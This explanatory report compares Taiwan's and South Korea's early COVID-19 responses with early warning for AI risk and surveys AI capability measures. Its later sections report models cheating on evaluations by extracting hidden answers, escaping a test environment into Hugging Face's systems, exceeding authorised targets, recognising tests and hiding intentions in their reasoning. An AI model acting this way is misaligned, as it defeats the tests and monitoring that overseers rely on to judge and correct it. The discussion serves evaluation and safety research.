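On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC) announced that its officials would board all 12 weekly flights from Wuhan and check passengers for fever and coughing before anyone got off. The officials did not expect a catastrophe. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that they called the inspections routine, thought SARS unlikely if Wuhan's information was accurate, and reminded the public of the fines for spreading rumours about epidemics. They acted because checking a few planes was worthwhile even if they were probably right about the risk.

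Taiwan CDC (2020) reported that experts who met on 2 January wanted hospitals to report severe pneumonia in anyone arriving from Wuhan, and staff to wear high-grade masks for risky procedures such as inserting a breathing tube. From 5 January, doctors tested recent travellers with symptoms for 26 known viruses, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* reports that Taiwan CDC's laboratory also began developing a test for the unknown disease within the first week.

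On 13 January, a Chinese official told visiting Taiwanese experts that he could not exclude limited spread between people. Two days later, Taiwan put the disease in the same legal category as Ebola and MERS, which let officials require reporting and impose quarantine. They did not use all of these powers immediately. For the time being they simply urged people returning from Wuhan to report any symptoms, according to The Standard's *Taiwan to enforce quarantine against Wuhan pneumonia*. By then inspectors had checked 1,193 passengers on 13 flights. Nine had symptoms, and all nine were later cleared.

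Taiwan activated its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January, before it had a confirmed case. It had created this arrangement after SARS so that one person could direct the response across ministries. The director of Taiwan's CDC, Chou Jih-haw, led the centre at first, and the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, took over within days. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* describes how the centre coordinated the ministries' resources and held daily press conferences. In Britain, by contrast, the prime minister's office relied on the health department's assurances that it could cope.

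Inspectors found Taiwan's first patient on 21 January on a flight from Wuhan. But fever checks alone could not have kept the virus out, because they missed infected people without symptoms. Measures introduced on 7 February also covered people without symptoms. Taiwan barred foreigners who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the previous 14 days and required residents returning from the mainland to stay at home for 14 days, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* that by 6 June Taiwan had 440 confirmed cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths.

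### South Korea's head start on testing

In 2015 one traveller brought MERS to South Korea and set off an outbreak that infected 186 people and killed at least 36. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* describes how the national disease agency at first ran every test itself. The agency brought in 17 local government laboratories only on 30 May, after the virus had spread through hospitals, and added commercial laboratories and hospitals in June. After the outbreak, South Korea passed a law that let the government approve an unlicensed test quickly in an emergency.

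South Korea was also practising for a very similar outbreak when the new virus emerged. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists worked through a scenario in which a South Korean family caught an unidentified pneumonia in China, according to PreventionWeb's *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*. The agency had a testing method by 4 January and began using it on suspected patients on 9 January. This must have been a general coronavirus test, because nobody published the new virus's genetic sequence until 11 January.

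On 27 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday, health officials summoned more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. South Korea had four known cases. The officials asked for a test immediately and promised to approve it quickly. Lee Sang-won, an infectious disease expert at the health agency, told Reuters that they "believed that it could develop into a pandemic" (The Japan Times (2020)). The agency approved the first company's test about a week later. If the virus had died out, the companies would have lost some development money and a few days of holiday.

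The law alone doesn't explain the result. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) points out that the United States was the only other country with such a law before the pandemic, and that both governments approved a test on the same day, 4 February. But the American approval was for the faulty CDC kit, while South Korean officials had used their law to bring in many manufacturers at once. By 14 March, South Korea had tested more than 248,000 people and found 8,086 cases, according to ProPublica.

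Kim traces the difference to the events that produced the two laws. Congress passed the American law after the anthrax attacks of 2001, mainly so that the government could distribute drugs and vaccines after an attack. South Korea passed its law in response to an epidemic in which testing had been too slow. Each country was faster at what its last emergency had taught it to do, so the United States was slower on testing but later authorised COVID-19 vaccines much sooner than South Korea.

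### Geography, luck and experience

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could monitor arrivals more easily than Germany or Italy could. Geography isn't the full explanation, because Britain is also an island. It made a border policy feasible, but Taiwan still had to adopt one. Taiwan was also unusually exposed. *Changes in Sex Life among People in Taiwan during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that early forecasts had predicted it would have the second-highest number of cases in the world because so many people travelled to and from China.

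Closing borders early was not enough either. Italy suspended flights from China and declared a state of emergency on 31 January, then discovered three weeks later that the virus was already spreading in Lombardy. Italy acted early and still did badly, so anyone who studies only Taiwan and South Korea will overrate early action. In February, Italy tested too few people with no link to China to reveal the outbreak.

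Luck probably helped Taiwan. Suppose each infected traveller who enters undetected has a 25% chance of starting an outbreak. Ten such travellers would have a 94% chance of starting at least one. If inspectors caught seven of the ten, the chance would fall to 58%, so even a country with good inspections would need luck to avoid an outbreak. South Korea is stronger evidence for preparation, because it had the bad luck of a large cluster at a church in the city of Daegu in February and still got the outbreak under control without locking down the whole country.

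The effect of recent experience is the hardest to separate from the other factors. SARS and MERS led to the command centre, the emergency law and the December exercise, but they also made the public cautious. South Koreans followed health advice more closely in 2020 than they had during MERS, and the country's market for face masks had more than doubled since 2015, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell how many infections the officials prevented and how many the public would have prevented anyway. Experience also doesn't guarantee a good response, since Wuhan's officials bypassed the reporting system that China had built after SARS. Still, both governments acted in January 2020 without knowing how bad the disease would be, which proves that officials could act on the evidence they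 had.

Neither place kept the virus out for good. Taiwan had a serious outbreak in May 2021, when few people there had been vaccinated, and both had very large waves in 2022. By then most adults in both places had been vaccinated, so a typical infection was much less likely to be fatal than it would have been in spring 2020.

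## How far does the comparison between COVID-19 and AI hold?

AI researchers began comparing COVID-19 with AI during the first wave of the pandemic. Some saw the pandemic as a rehearsal for AI and thought most governments had failed it. Others thought the failure predicted little about AI because a virus is so unlike a computer program.

### Krakovna's argument and its critics

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for the comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a *slow takeoff*, AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to see it happening. She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by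 ordinary standards.

Krakovna argued that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved. A slow takeoff would give societies experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that there was a problem, but in her view most governments had similar advantages with COVID-19 and used them badly. They didn't adapt what they had learned from SARS to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still called the danger overblown, and wanting to act early seemed like panic rather than prudence. Taiwan and South Korea did better, but each had recently suffered an outbreak of a similar disease.

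Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, replied that the pandemic had brought many new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. He expected fewer surprises from AI, because whatever makes weak systems pursue the wrong goals will probably affect strong ones too. Krakovna answered that planners could have foreseen the shortage. Shah later conceded that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, so new problems couldn't explain the failure. The contamination of test kits supports his concession, since it was not a new kind of problem.

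Shah's point about time is harder to answer. Most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, and if infections double every 3.5 days, they multiply about 130,000-fold in that time. If a dangerous kind of AI takes four years to develop, two months is 4% of the time available. But governments acted in March partly because hospitals were filling, and Shah acknowledged that AI might never produce a crisis that forces a decision. Without one, even years may not be enough. Britain, for example, rehearsed for a MERS outbreak in 2016, but its plan in 2020 was still for influenza.

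Shah also argued that people can prevent dangerous AI but can only respond to a new disease. Krakovna objected that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals can prevent some pandemics. Shah agreed, but said nobody could hope to prevent them all. He is right that dangerous AI is easier to prevent, since a company chooses whether to release a model. But that choice only helps if somebody discovers the danger before the release and has the power to stop it.

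Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, disagreed with Krakovna and thought the pandemic was more like a *fast takeoff*, in which a very powerful system appears after a long period when AI hardly mattered. He said the effects of AI in a slow takeoff would be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu. Another commenter replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given governments plenty of warning.

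Krakovna partly agreed with Barnett and said she was not very confident in the analogy. She suggested that the 2020 response was the better guide to an AI crisis lasting months, while the poor preparation before 2020 was the better guide to a slow takeoff. She also doubted that obvious effects of AI would make people worry about future ones. For example, if every home had a robot, some owners would decide that AI was harmless because their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

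In 2023 Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that governments were already paying attention. He cited President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit and hearings in Congress, all while AI had barely affected the economy. He expected rules to tighten as AI visibly grew more capable over the years, and worried more about bad rules than about too few. These events are good evidence that politicians can respond before a disaster. They are weak evidence that the response will last, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

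### Do governments learn from a disaster?

If governments learn from disasters, a small AI disaster might prepare them for a larger one. Krakovna later found some evidence of such learning in the responses to new variants. She thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron, in late 2021, than against the original virus. But Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and both Britain and Canada banned travel because of Omicron when it was already spreading at home. She concluded that institutions could improve with practice, at least on warnings like ones they had seen before.

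Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, was more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he noted that even after a pandemic, governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Few people have a financial interest in that research, whereas companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue developing AI, so he expected governments to do much less about AI. Commenters replied that governments had acted on other threats, including the Y2K computer bug and asteroids.

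Soares's claim that reformers had achieved "approximately nothing" was too strong. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, by the policy researcher Akash Wasil, describes a US law passed after COVID-19 that set up a pandemic office in the White House and required it to run drills. President Trump also restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research in May 2025, but that was five years after the pandemic began, which supports Soares's view that reform is slow.

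*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written after the acute phase of the pandemic, predicts that the response to AI will be middling, as it was for COVID-19, with partial fixes and a lot of misinformation. One commenter objected that a middling response might not be enough for humanity to survive. Predicting how well governments will respond isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow. A middling response to COVID-19 still left most people alive because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected.

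### Is AI in its February 2020?

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) brought the comparison to a much larger audience. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. The world changed within about three weeks. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase, but of something much bigger.

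Most of Shumer's evidence came from his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find the app built and tested. He expected the same to happen soon in law, finance, medicine and other office work. His experience was good evidence about software but much weaker about other jobs, and he has a financial interest in AI.

The comparison is also little help in judging timing. August (2025) reports in *Something's Coming* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likened the moment to late February 2020 around New Year 2025. Shumer was still comparing AI to February 2020 more than 13 months later.

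In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, policy researchers Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do complex work quickly but objected to the pandemic framing. They argued that it spreads fear, pushes legislators to clamp down and distracts people from the benefits. One of their examples is a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find experts who could treat him. They are a little unfair to Shumer, whose main advice was to spend an hour a day using AI. But they identify a real difference between the two cases. Holding back a model can deprive people of something useful, which suppressing a virus does not, so false alarms about AI do additional harm.

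The broadcaster John Coogan made a mathematical objection. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, pointed out that infections follow a logistic curve, which levels off because the virus runs out of people to infect. In the simplest version, the growth rate is

r × (1 − N/K)

where r is the initial growth rate, N is the number of people infected so far and K is the maximum. With a maximum of 8 billion people, growth would still be at 99% of its initial rate after 80 million infections. The eventual limit was therefore no comfort in February 2020. Coogan accepts that AI is growing exponentially now and has plenty of room left, but he expects bottlenecks to give people time to adjust.

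Coogan is more persuasive about who will be affected. Anyone could catch COVID-19, but better coding software has little effect on a surgeon whose patients still want a human to operate. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, similarly argues that AI has to get through markets, regulation and slow-moving organisations before it has its effects, which the virus did not. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that office work will change within weeks. They are less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI.

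### Which differences matter for monitoring?

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks people should compare AI with disease much less. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he notes that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and scientists increasingly understand, while AI could do harm through computers, financial systems or politics. Health agencies also have decades of experience with measures that partly work. One commenter replied that nobody can judge an analogy without knowing what point it is meant to support. Manheim still objected to the claim that governments should regulate AI as they do pathogens, but accepted that COVID-19 had shown the need to intervene early when something grows exponentially.

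That is a sensible way to divide the question. The biology of the virus says almost nothing about AI. The conduct of officials is more relevant, because in both cases a few people see the evidence first, the danger may grow while others wait for proof, and precautions have a cost before anyone knows whether they were necessary. The main differences are these:

| | COVID-19 | AI | Effect on early warning |
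|---|---|---|---|
| First chance to test | After people fell ill | Before release | Easier |
| Behaviour under test | A virus cannot recognise a test | Some models can | Harder |
| Unit to count | Confirmed cases | None agreed | Harder |
| Growth of harm | Often a steady doubling at first | May jump | Harder |
| Best evidence | Hospitals and laboratories in many countries | A few companies | Harder for outsiders |
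| Cost of precaution | Lost trade, travel and freedom | Lost revenue, benefits and strategic lead | Harder to get a warning heard |

### Testing before release

Doctors in Wuhan could study the virus only after it had made people ill. A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, which is the best reason to expect earlier warnings for AI. But tests before release will miss some dangers, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Officials in January 2020 were too reassured by "no evidence" of spread between people, and it would be a similar mistake to treat a clean test result as proof that a model is safe.

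Medicines are a closer comparison to AI than viruses are, because companies test them before sale and regulators keep monitoring them afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends this kind of surveillance for AI capabilities. Regulators in the United States and the European Union run databases of suspected side effects, so finding problems doesn't depend entirely on the manufacturer. Suppose a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case, but if a million people take the drug, about 100 will have it. Rare failures of a widely used model would be just as easy to miss before release.

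Early detection also helps little if nobody has planned what to do next, and this lesson from COVID-19 applies to AI almost unchanged. Britain had a working test for the virus early in 2020 but no plan for a lockdown. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Wasil imagined the US Department of Energy finding a model that can help develop new weapons of mass destruction. He expected the government's response to be rushed, because Biden's order provided for tests but didn't specify what should follow a bad result.

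### Counting without a unit

Confirmed cases of COVID-19 are roughly comparable with one another, but AI incidents can be as different as a chatbot's false accusation and a fatal car crash. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that even for incidents of one kind, a rising count can mean that the systems have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that journalists have become more interested.

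The paper tested how much this matters using driverless cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days and state how many miles their cars have driven. It compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news coverage. Between 2019 and early 2025, the two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The news-based count accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported collisions. Allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

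The number of incidents in the news stayed about flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while mileage figures show that driving increased. The rate per mile may therefore have fallen, although that trend could be chance. Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts who know the industry interpret the counts. They show that someone reading the incident reports could tell when the company Cruise began and stopped operating in California. This is a weak test of the method, since they already knew what had happened to Cruise.

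The lack of a standard unit for counting AI incidents makes early warning harder, but the pandemic had a milder version of the same problem. Imperial College London needed passenger numbers to interpret three cases abroad. Anyone who counts AI incidents likewise needs to know how many people use the systems and how hard people are looking for failures.

### Harm that arrives in jumps

Barnett expects capabilities to rise continuously over years, whereas *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that they can emerge abruptly. Both can be right, because steady improvement in skill may suddenly change what a model can accomplish. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 80% it succeeds in 11%, at 90% in 35% and at 95% in 60%, so someone who counted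 only successful attacks would see very few for a long time and then a rapid increase.

Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) may be an example of a jump. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents and found few before a surge in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of the software, they dated the change to March 2022, and the adjusted level stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The exact date is doubtful because they measured the software's popularity by how many people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also identified the change in hindsight, so their finding doesn't show that anyone could have recognised it in March 2022.

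Sudden jumps in AI capabilities make early warning harder because the past growth rate no longer shows how much time is left. They also strengthen the case for preparing before the evidence is complete. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber could stop its whole programme immediately, but nobody could do the same with deepfake software because users had copied it thousands of times. Once people have downloaded a model, they can do much less with a warning about it, even if it is accurate.

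### Private evidence and costly precautions

Although Wuhan's officials could hide infections among hospital staff, they could not stop a Thai laboratory from testing a traveller from Wuhan. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an unreleased AI model, so until the company releases it or gives them access, they mostly have to rely on what the company and its employees disclose. Shumer says that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the technology, and that the free versions most people use are more than a year behind the paid ones. If so, public opinion about AI is out of date even when companies conceal nothing.

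*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body, funded independently of the industry, to monitor AI agents in use. It would work from public sources, and government AI safety institutes would link it to confidential data. Monitoring public sources could reveal strange behaviour by systems already in use, but it would probably miss a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. Inspection would be easier for AI than for disease, because a government with the legal power to inspect would need to visit a handful of companies instead of thousands of hospitals. The reprimand of Li Wenliang is also a reason to protect employees who report a danger.

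The incentive to discount a warning is probably stronger for AI than it was for COVID-19, even where the evidence is better. The AI companies with the best evidence stand to lose revenue if they act on it, and a government that slows its own companies may fear that a rival country will overtake it. China risked losing trade by reporting its outbreak, but nobody gained a strategic lead by letting the virus spread.

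The first precautions can also be narrower for AI. Delaying one model for a month could be expensive for its developer, but it wouldn't require millions of people to stay at home. A government can start with cheap measures before it knows how serious the danger is, as Taiwan and South Korea did in January 2020. It could pay for further tests of a model or write an emergency plan.

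## Which measures of AI capability give early warning?

Measures of AI capability differ in how early they can give warning, as measures of COVID-19 did. In January 2020, flight data from Wuhan showed that the virus was likely to spread to Thailand and Japan before either country had found a patient, whereas each confirmed case reflected an infection about ten days old. In AI, companies order computer chips long before they finish training a model on them, but nobody can test whether a model helps people make weapons until the model exists.

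### Computing power and investment

More powerful models generally need more computing power to train, so companies' spending on chips and data centres is an early hint of what they will be able to build. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, leading US companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

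Figures on data centre construction and spending can give a year or more of warning, because a data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But the figures show only which companies could train a more powerful model, not what it will be able to do. Spending is also only a rough measure of computing power, because the price and performance of chips change.

### How long a task can a model complete?

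METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do by the length of the tasks they complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on most of its more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

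A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an employee's work. The tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while most jobs depend on colleagues and on knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023, and the faster rate means about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, estimated current growth at about tenfold a year but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

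By then the best models were reaching the limit of what METR could measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

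Suppose a government wants a warning before models can do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the three ways of counting leave very different amounts of time:

| How METR counts cheating | Sol's time horizon | Time until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) | 16 months |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) | 5 months |
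| As success | Over 270 hours | None |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure unlikely. In November 2025, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so even the lowest estimate for Sol implies that the horizon doubled about twice in seven months.

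The figures also arrive late. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a result only once the model is public. It skips some models, and by mid-2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. The trend can still give months of warning if the next few models follow it.

### Tests for particular dangers

Companies test new models for specific dangerous abilities, usually around the time of release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, a rating that requires stronger safeguards. None reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These results are far more specific than a time horizon, but they describe models that already exist. The warning may come only weeks before release, or too late if the company's staff are already using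 the model.

Government institutes also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has about $88 million a year, according to CNAS, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million. In July 2026 the British institute published tests in which every frontier model either cheated or tried to. These results are a useful check on METR's experience with Sol because they come from a different tester.

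Testers can miss a danger they didn't think to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised targets. Without the safeguards used in its public version, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The result would have been a useful early warning if OpenAI had run the test a month or two sooner.

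### How much does AI speed up AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities may improve faster, leaving less time than past trends would imply. At twice the pace, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 65 days, and the 16 months in the example above would fall to eight.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is an easy way to measure this, but not a very good one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from automated research was very low, but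 it asked Anthropic to report indicators that would change earlier.

Anthropic's current threshold is based on results rather than opinions. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's July 2026 safety policy sets two conditions for meeting it. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than something else such as more computing power.

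In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report. The company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to be reassuring.

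METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

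The range around that estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3, so progress may have been well short of the threshold or well past it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

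AI can speed up research without fully automating it. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research. Research could still go twice as fast if AI mainly sped up programming and experiments while people supplied most of the ideas. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. If people still have to supply the ideas, that is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation, but not to doubt the acceleration that has already happened.

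### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters can look years ahead, further than any test, but AI has recently progressed faster than even a very aggressive forecast. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of that timeline.

Some specialists in measuring AI were much further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that the time horizon for such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

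These errors resemble those of the volunteers in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments. Two examples can't show that forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress, but they are a good reason to prepare for a dangerous capability to arrive well before experts expect it.

### A model of the delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how long testers take to notice that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. They measure danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. The model has four main quantities:

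- *y*ₜ is the true danger level of the most capable system at time *t*.
- *y*\* is the threshold.
- *r*(*y*) is the test sensitivity, or how good the available tests are at detecting danger at level *y*.
- *ŷ* is the testers' estimate, which is the highest level they have seen a system reach.

Since testers can only find abilities that a system has, *ŷ* is never above *y*ₜ in the model. It is usually below, because testers miss things. Once the true level has passed the threshold, the chance that they have noticed is

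P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

The integral adds up the test sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)), and the estimate is about 1/*k* levels below the true level.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 2, testers notice the crossing after half a step on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, there is an 8% chance (exp(−0.5 × 5)) that they haven't noticed by the time danger reaches 10, and if they do notice by then, they take about 1.5 steps on average.

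The results get much worse if good tests run out soon after the threshold. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker testers have a 41% chance of missing the crossing completely, since exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 0.41. The better testers miss it about 9% of the time. If the threshold lies well above the point where good tests run out, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time. Good tests therefore need to extend past the threshold.

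Testing only at high capability levels doesn't work, because testers can't see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests close to current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers. Lower thresholds also help, because they leave more room for tests to detect when a model is crossing one. Starting early helps too, because testers who start late have to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

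Competition lengthens the delay by encouraging companies to spend less time on testing. Motivated reasoning is another risk, according to the paper. Staff facing a deadline may dismiss a correct positive result as a false alarm, so the warning fails even though the tests worked.

The numbers are only illustrations, and the paper explains why *r*(*y*) is hard to work out for real tests. There is some evidence from 2026, though. METR's tasks become unreliable above 16 hours, much like the drop in sensitivity in the example, so testers would usually miss the crossing of a 160-hour threshold. The model also assumes that tests never overstate danger, but Sol's cheating could have pushed its score far too high.

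METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, a delay of 113 days. At a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 during that delay.

### Why tests miss things

Testers may fail to get the best performance out of a model, which is called weak *elicitation*. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 20% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do it. A criminal who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. METR reduces the problem by first trying different tools and instructions on a set of practice tasks. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version of Sol for testing, because a refusal shows very little about whether a model could have helped.

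A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. The commentary also mentions that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Disease surveillance guards against unnoticed gaps by making clinics report even when they have no cases. AI companies could similarly send their filters regular test requests that should trigger them.

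Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. If a model breaks the rules in 10% of real tasks but recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, testers will see it break the rules in only 1% of tests. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

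Many testers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating or suspects it is being tested. A company can make this evidence unreliable by penalising the model for what it writes there. METR credited OpenAI with not doing this, because such training pressures a model to hide its intentions. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 40 tasks out of 100 and mentions them in 30. After training with such a penalty, it might still take shortcuts in 40 tasks but mention them in only 10. Testers would then see two thirds fewer shortcuts, although the model was cheating as often as before.

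This makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI would probably have noticed something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised targets in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. That may be a real improvement, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game such tests.

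METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's conclusion that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Like the reports of "no evidence" from Wuhan, a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it when the risk was high.

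Finally, the most capable models are often not public. CNAS reports that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. If time horizons double every 131 days, a two-month lead makes them about 1.4 times as long, or 1.9 times if they double twice as fast. Outsiders who test only public models will be behind by at least that much.

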